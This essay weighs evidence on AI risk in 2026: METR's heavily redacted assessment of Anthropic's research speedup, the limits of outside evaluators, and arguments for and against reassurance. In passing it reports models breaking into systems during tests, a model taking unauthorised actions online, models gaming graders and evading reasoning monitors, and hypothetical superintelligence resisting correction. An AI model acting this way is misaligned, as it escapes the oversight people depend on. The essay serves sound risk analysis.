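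METR had much better access for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which the company said in August it had not reached.

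These two findings don't conflict. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, because the company then has time to prepare.

The disagreement was partly about wording. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold applied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

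Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic had to decide how to treat a borderline case. It told the public it hadn't met the threshold, and in November it announced that it had.

### How much has Anthropic sped up?

METR's staff examined the acceleration in Anthropic's model development from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR also saw data on computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse the data.

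METR got more access than it had expected, according to Brinsa. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column of the table converts each rate into months of progress at the earlier pace.

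| Estimate | Rate compared with before | Earlier progress now made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | About 24 months (16 to 36) |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | About 23 months (18 to 34) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | About 17 months |

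The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more precise than it is. It accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or different assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was.

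METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, but Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of it is due to AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, staff also said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

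All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model has succeeded. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how well the estimates apply to more complex work. AP (2026) reported in one sentence that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

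### What the redactions hide

METR had sole control over the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

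One especially important missing part is the analysis of what could stop research from accelerating further over the next year. METR found no obvious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published benchmarks, but outsiders can't tell whether he is right.

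Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, admitted that they made METR's work harder to check and said that the details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible. Publishing methods for faster AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous, and those methods are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

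Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that malicious actors could use some of the information. Secrets shared with evaluators could also be stolen. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

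Readers can still learn something from a heavily redacted assessment. Suppose METR saw ten pieces of evidence, six suggesting fast progress and four suggesting slow progress, and Anthropic redacted the four. Readers would see only the evidence of fast progress, but METR's conclusion would take account of all ten pieces. That conclusion can therefore be more reliable than one drawn from the published evidence alone. However, METR can't account for evidence that Anthropic never showed it.

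METR could also have misjudged what it saw. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

An outsider can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, since even the lowest published estimate of the speedup is above 1. The estimate of a rough doubling is also credible, because METR and Anthropic arrived at similar figures and METR had no obvious reason to please the company. The claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that nothing obvious will stop it are much harder to assess, and they matter most for what happens next.

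Some outside evaluations involve less secrecy. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the misalignment risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to disclose whether their agents misbehave than how they speed up research.

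In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of the companies' claims are too vague to check, so checking them isn't the most urgent task. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy safeguards that work, and independent scientists could contribute without taking anyone's judgement on trust.

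Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to check the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire friendly ones without anyone noticing. Cotra offers the Hugging Face investigation, which she helped write, as an example of what is possible. The investigators didn't publish their prompts or code, but she thinks they explained enough of their evidence and methods for a careful reader's interpretation to be about as good as hers.

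### Access, money and power

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Evaluators who work inside a company in this way are called embedded evaluators. The table compares this arrangement with other ways of checking a company's claims.

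| | Company's own review | Invited reviewers | Embedded evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything | The company's report, sometimes with private data | Close to that of the company's risk team | Mostly what companies agree to share |
| Independence | None | Outside organisation chosen by the company | The same, but working alongside staff | Independent of companies, but not of politicians |
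| Funding | The company | METR uses its own funds, plus free model access | The same in METR's case | Taxpayers |
| Right to publish | The company decides | Varies. Anthropic could veto METR's October review | METR publishes its conclusions, subject to limits on confidential details | The institute publishes, usually without companies' secrets |
| Power to act | Executives can stop a model | None | None | Britain's and America's institutes can't block a release |

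A company reviewing itself has the best access but can still miss things, and preparing for an outside check can bring them to light. Anthropic's July search of its test records found three break-ins but missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August only because it was gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

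Embedded evaluators can also improve security even when the public learns few of the details. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research had similar results (METR's *Updates*, October 2026). The companies can fix such weaknesses even if outsiders never read about them, which is a good argument for accepting limited access rather than none.

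METR's need for access threatens its independence more than its need for money. It has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it evaluates, but it does depend on them for access and for free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to several others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators limits the influence of any one friendly organisation, although Anthropic still chooses them all.

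METR's November findings contradicted Anthropic's stated position on the research threshold two weeks before the company went public, and Anthropic let METR publish them. That is encouraging, but a company that disliked the next findings could still end the arrangement unless a law required it to continue.

Government institutes don't need a company's permission to exist, and they can be frank about their own mistakes. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Government tests can therefore create risks, and the institute still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

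Unlike METR, governments can demand evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted assessment. Lawmakers and their advisers could then examine the analysis of bottlenecks without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

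## How strong are the arguments for and against reassurance?

Members of Congress could read every redacted page of METR's assessment and still disagree about how much to worry, because the evidence concerns existing models, while most of the argument is about future ones.

### Low risk now and high risk later

The simplest argument for reassurance has three premises:

1. People who have examined today's models judge the risk of catastrophe from them to be low.
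2. No AI system has caused a catastrophe.
3. The next models will be much like today's.

So there is little reason to worry about the coming years.

The first two premises are fairly well supported. Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from its own models as low, and METR agreed that the risk from automated research was low. The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise, which people often leave unstated.

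Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepts the first premise and rejects the third. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from self-improving AI, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

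His two judgements can both be true, for example if the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year.

| Year | Risk in that year | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 1.28% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.12% | 9.9% |

About half of the ten-year risk falls in the last year. People would have a 99.7% chance of getting through the first five years safely, so doing so would teach them almost nothing about the last five.

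Hubinger is worried about a new kind of system rather than steady growth in risk. To use invented figures, someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within the decade, and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it did, would put the combined risk at 12%. Critics can dispute both numbers. GDN Online notes that Hubinger didn't spell out how AI would wipe people out, and his own estimate is a personal judgement rather than a measurement. But a finding that today's models are low-risk doesn't refute that estimate.

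### Amodei's case for careful choices

Hubinger's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful. His November essay supports the first two premises of this argument:

1. The size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.
2. The right choices can make it very small, though never zero.
3. Developers and governments will make those choices.

So the risk will be very small.

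Amodei is surely right to reject the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. OpenAI, for example, could have monitored its cyber tests in July, but chose to do so only afterwards.

The second premise is harder to defend. Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Choosing carefully helps only if one of the options is good enough. Amodei can reply that waiting is also a choice, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be more reassuring if the company had said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

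Amodei proposes laws to help make the third premise true, and doesn't claim that it already is. He also relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to its competitors. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

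There is some evidence that good safety practices spread between companies, since 11 others adopted safety policies after Anthropic published the first. But several companies have also weakened their promises to pause, so bad practices may spread too. Amodei also admits that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic may therefore be improving other companies' safeguards while leaving everyone less time to develop them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

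### Does AI spread slowly enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are reassuring for a different reason. They set out their view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

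1. A new ability changes the world only after people turn it into products, adopt them and reorganise their work around them.
2. These steps usually take years or decades.
3. Institutions can use that time to notice problems and adapt.

So society should prepare to cope with problems as they appear, and drastic controls on AI are unnecessary.

For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings around many small motors. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay, points out that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, although AI once seemed likely to replace them.

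But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't delay an accident inside an AI company. The July break-in involved a research model that OpenAI had never released. Criminals can also start using a model the day it comes out, without waiting for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is to make society more resilient. Securing software better, for example, makes it harder for a person, a criminal's agent or an escaped model to break in. Resilience helps less against a system that can find new weaknesses faster than people can repair the old ones.

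Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, is the latest statement of the argument. He says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it", partly because he thinks no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be true of jobs, but the risk of an agent escaping doesn't depend on job losses.

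Four months after the keynote, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Roughly doubling progress on well-specified tasks isn't yet the kind of discontinuity Narayanan describes, but it is a reason to keep checking whether his condition still holds. Anyone who cites his argument as reassurance should also state that condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the other side's remedies, arguing in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) that drastic interventions would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal. For instance, a government that allowed only three companies to build advanced AI might reduce the chance of an escape, but it would also concentrate power and leave fewer outsiders able to find the models' faults. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) consider it hard to find a middle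 ground between their view and forecasts of imminent superintelligence. That is probably true of the forecasts but less so of the policies, since incident reports and properly isolated test environments make sense on either view.

### Are fears of extinction overstated?

Some critics think the catastrophic forecasts were never credible. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of them since at least 2018. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

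Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's objection that such arguments pile up "one dubious assumption after another". His reasoning is sound. If a story depends on five things happening, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, its overall chance is only 0.24%.

The result depends on the percentages, though. With a 60% chance at each step, the story has a chance of about 8%, which is not reassuring. And a detailed story can be very unlikely even when its ending isn't, because other stories may end the same way. Four independent routes to the same ending, each with a 3% chance, would give that ending a chance of about 11%. Pinker could fairly answer that people who add up routes must first show that each one is realistic.

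Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related complaint using a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage it. For extinction, the exposure is every present and future human life, so even a tiny hazard produces an enormous risk. Everything then depends on the hazard. The warnings often describe it only as "AI", and Benthall wants a more precise description.

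People who fear superintelligence often defend forecasts that lack details by saying that a beginner can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. The analogy explains why a forecaster might be unable to give details. It doesn't show that the forecast is right, because grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners and superintelligence has no record. A warning without details is also hard to disprove, and it is hard to act on because engineers need a specific threat to design a safeguard against, such as an agent that copies its own weights to another company's servers.

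The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. A product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors, but companies also profit from seeming safe. Anthropic answered its departing researcher by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. That compares Anthropic with its rivals, so it could be true even if no company's safeguards were good enough. Claims of danger and claims of safety both have to be checked, whatever a company's motive for making them.

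Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the focus on catastrophe lets companies neglect ordinary harm. According to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she thinks Anthropic has worried too much about distant disasters and too little about errors and misuse today. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. If Khlaaf is right, people should shift some of their worry from extinction to the harm AI is already doing.

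*The basic argument for AI safety* says that even a 1% chance of developers building something within a decade that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. A commenter objects that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, and that current models aren't leading towards it. It is fair to ask for evidence, since anyone can attach a 1% chance to almost anything. But models have since solved famous mathematical problems and broken into a hardened network without help, so 1% no longer looks arbitrary.

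### What AI researchers told surveys

Surveys give some idea of how widely researchers share these worries. The table gives the results of three. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the first two, which asked about extinction. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, ran the third, which asked whether current methods could produce general intelligence.

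| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers, divided between questions | Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | A different group of the same researchers | Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
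| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, divided between questions | The first question again | Median 5% |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 AI researchers | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence | 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

Respondents in 2022 rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI in general, which is impossible because the first is one form of the second. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the gap, but the inconsistency suggests that these numbers are rough impressions. Only about 17% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

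Hubinger's estimate is a considerably stronger claim than the survey's 10% median, because he was talking about the next ten years and the survey question set no deadline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes the two figures as close.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cites the AAAI result among other doubts about current methods. The result offers limited reassurance because the association published it in March 2025, before nearly all the results and incidents of 2026. Developers have since changed their methods, for example by using far more reinforcement learning, so the respondents could have been right about "current AI approaches" and still have underestimated what came next. The question was also about general intelligence rather than danger. Only the two AI Impacts surveys covered extinction.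 Their medians suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't establish whether the true probability is 0.5% or 20%.

### Will today's methods work on stronger models?

The most pessimistic argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

1. Training doesn't let developers choose exactly what a model will aim for.
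2. When today's models turn out to have the wrong aims, people can correct them.
3. An AI much more capable than people could prevent them from correcting it.
4. Developers can therefore practise only on systems whose failures people survive, and their methods must then work the first time on a system whose failures people wouldn't survive.

So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

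Current evidence supports the first premise. Models have learned to get high scores from graders instead of doing what developers intended. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Many researchers dispute the fourth premise because they expect AI to improve in steps. Developers could then test their methods on each new model and repair them before building the next. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also hope stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. This is a good reply if the steps are small, the tests are informative and developers have time to act on them. If a method has a 95% chance of still working after each step, its chance of still working after ten steps without repairs is only about 60%. Repairs could make that chance much higher,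 but developers have to notice a failure before they can repair it.

Such a failure can come quickly, as it did when OpenAI's models gained much more control over their written reasoning in about six months. OpenAI noticed the change and published it, as optimists would expect. But it released GPT-6 Astra before it had an equally good replacement for the lost monitoring ability.

Yoshua Bengio concludes that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause a catastrophe. This is a weaker claim than near-certain death, and the evidence supports it much better. Some safety tools have worked better on larger models. But Bengio's conclusion is enough reason to reject a promise that risk will stay low, because anyone making that promise has to explain why safety methods will keep working.

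### Does competition erode promises?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the centre also objected in its announcement that Anthropic was presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

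A more general argument lies behind these accusations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle":

1. A company that keeps expensive safety promises can fall behind companies that don't.
2. It loosens its promises to keep up.
3. Looser promises speed up development, which puts more pressure on everyone else to loosen theirs.

So nobody should rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive.

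Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause fits this argument well, but its six-week training delay fits less well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. One morning's trading doesn't prove that investors like caution, but the delay evidently didn't make them panic.

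The centre could answer that a company can accept a short delay but might not be able to accept a long one. Amodei has suggested that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, is trying a wait of only 14 days. This supports a milder version of the argument, that competition doesn't rule out caution but limits how cautious a company will be on its own.

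More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They agree on little else. Soares signed, and so did Pinker and Gary Marcus, who had told the public not to worry about extinction by 2030. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many experts expect a catastrophe. But Pinker's signature shows that someone can think fears of extinction are exaggerated and still not trust a company's claims about safety.

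The statement singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Max Tegmark, another signatory, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which gave Anthropic the highest grade in its safety index, a C+. He can consistently believe both that Anthropic is the safest company in the index and that it isn't safe.

### What insiders' warnings are worth

Jacob Coxon spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

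By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

People who treat these resignations as evidence argue that insiders know things the public doesn't, and that someone who gives up a good job to issue a warning probably means it. The resignations are hard to explain as marketing, as Ball's theory would require. But thousands of people with similar knowledge have stayed. People who already fear AI may also be more likely both to join a company like Anthropic and to leave it in protest, so we can't infer from a few departures what a typical employee thinks.

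Some of the people who stayed, though, agreed with Coxon about the danger. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already asked for tools to slow automated AI development. Their views aren't fully independent, because colleagues read the same papers and persuade one another.

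Insiders' testimony is most valuable when it concerns what they have seen. Robinson was well placed to know how OpenAI produced its safety reports, and Coxon to know how colleagues talked about racing. Neither has seen a superintelligence, so their resignations are better evidence against the claim that the companies have the problem under control than for any particular probability of extinction.

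### What reassurance and alarm do to people

Reassuring people about AI risk can also increase that risk. If voters believe that experts have dealt with the problem, politicians have less reason to pass laws and companies have less reason to spend money on safeguards. Even accurate reassurance can have this effect if people hear "the risk is low" and forget that it applies only to this year's models.

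Alarm can prompt governments to act. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new AI safety rules after Coxon resigned. The White House accord followed within three weeks. But a summer of break-ins had come first, so it's impossible to say how much of the response was due to Coxon's warning.

Pinker fears that constant warnings make people give up. *A Detailed Critique of One Section* quotes his evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that "the world's future looks grim so we have to focus on looking after ourselves". But a survey can't show that the belief caused the attitude, since gloomy people may simply agree with gloomy statements. The researchers, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, also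 found that almost 80% of all respondents agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future, so many people evidently held both views.

Experiments are more informative because the researchers decide who sees which message. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against one version of Khlaaf's complaint, at least for the public, but it doesn't show how companies divide their safety budgets, which was her main concern.

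Research on other dangers suggests that frightening messages usually work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined studies, many of them about health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, the messages moved people's attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do. Someone warned about smoking can quit, but most people can do little about AI beyond voting, campaigning or choosing where to work, so a warning with no suggestions seems more likely to produce the fatalism Pinker describes.

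The outcome is also a poor guide to which forecasters deserve trust. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that his warning will look like a false alarm and that people who told everyone to relax will look wise. The public can judge forecasters more fairly by asking them what they expect to see along the way, such as how soon AI will be able to do a researcher's job, and then checking their answers.

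### The Challenger estimates

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Their answers ranged from about 1 flight in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

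Before Challenger, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. That record couldn't settle the disagreement.

| | If the engineers were right | If the managers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 safe flights | 79% | 99.98% |
| Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | 22% | 0.025% |

Twenty-four safe flights were likely under either estimate, so they were only weak evidence for the managers' figure. A loss by the 25th flight was almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

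The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that AI is safe, for the same reason. NASA also had warnings before the Challenger launch. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but managers came to accept the damage because those flights had landed safely. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. OpenAI's staff similarly let their cyber tests continue after early warnings.

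In other ways the comparison fails. NASA's managers were far more confident than its engineers, but if Marks is right, the senior people at AI companies are the more worried ones. Amodei himself warns the public. The problem at those companies is more that leaders continue despite believing the warnings than that they dismiss them.

The engineers' estimate also had a much better basis than anyone's estimate of extinction. They understood how rockets fail, could inspect the boosters after each flight, and were predicting the loss of a machine they had designed. The shuttle's record later showed that they were roughly right, but that doesn't support Hubinger's 10%, which could be far too high or far too low. More safe years with weaker models won't show which.

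After the Challenger accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the boosters and flew again. A society could recover in the same way from many AI disasters, including some very bad ones, but not from human extinction or from permanently losing control of AI.
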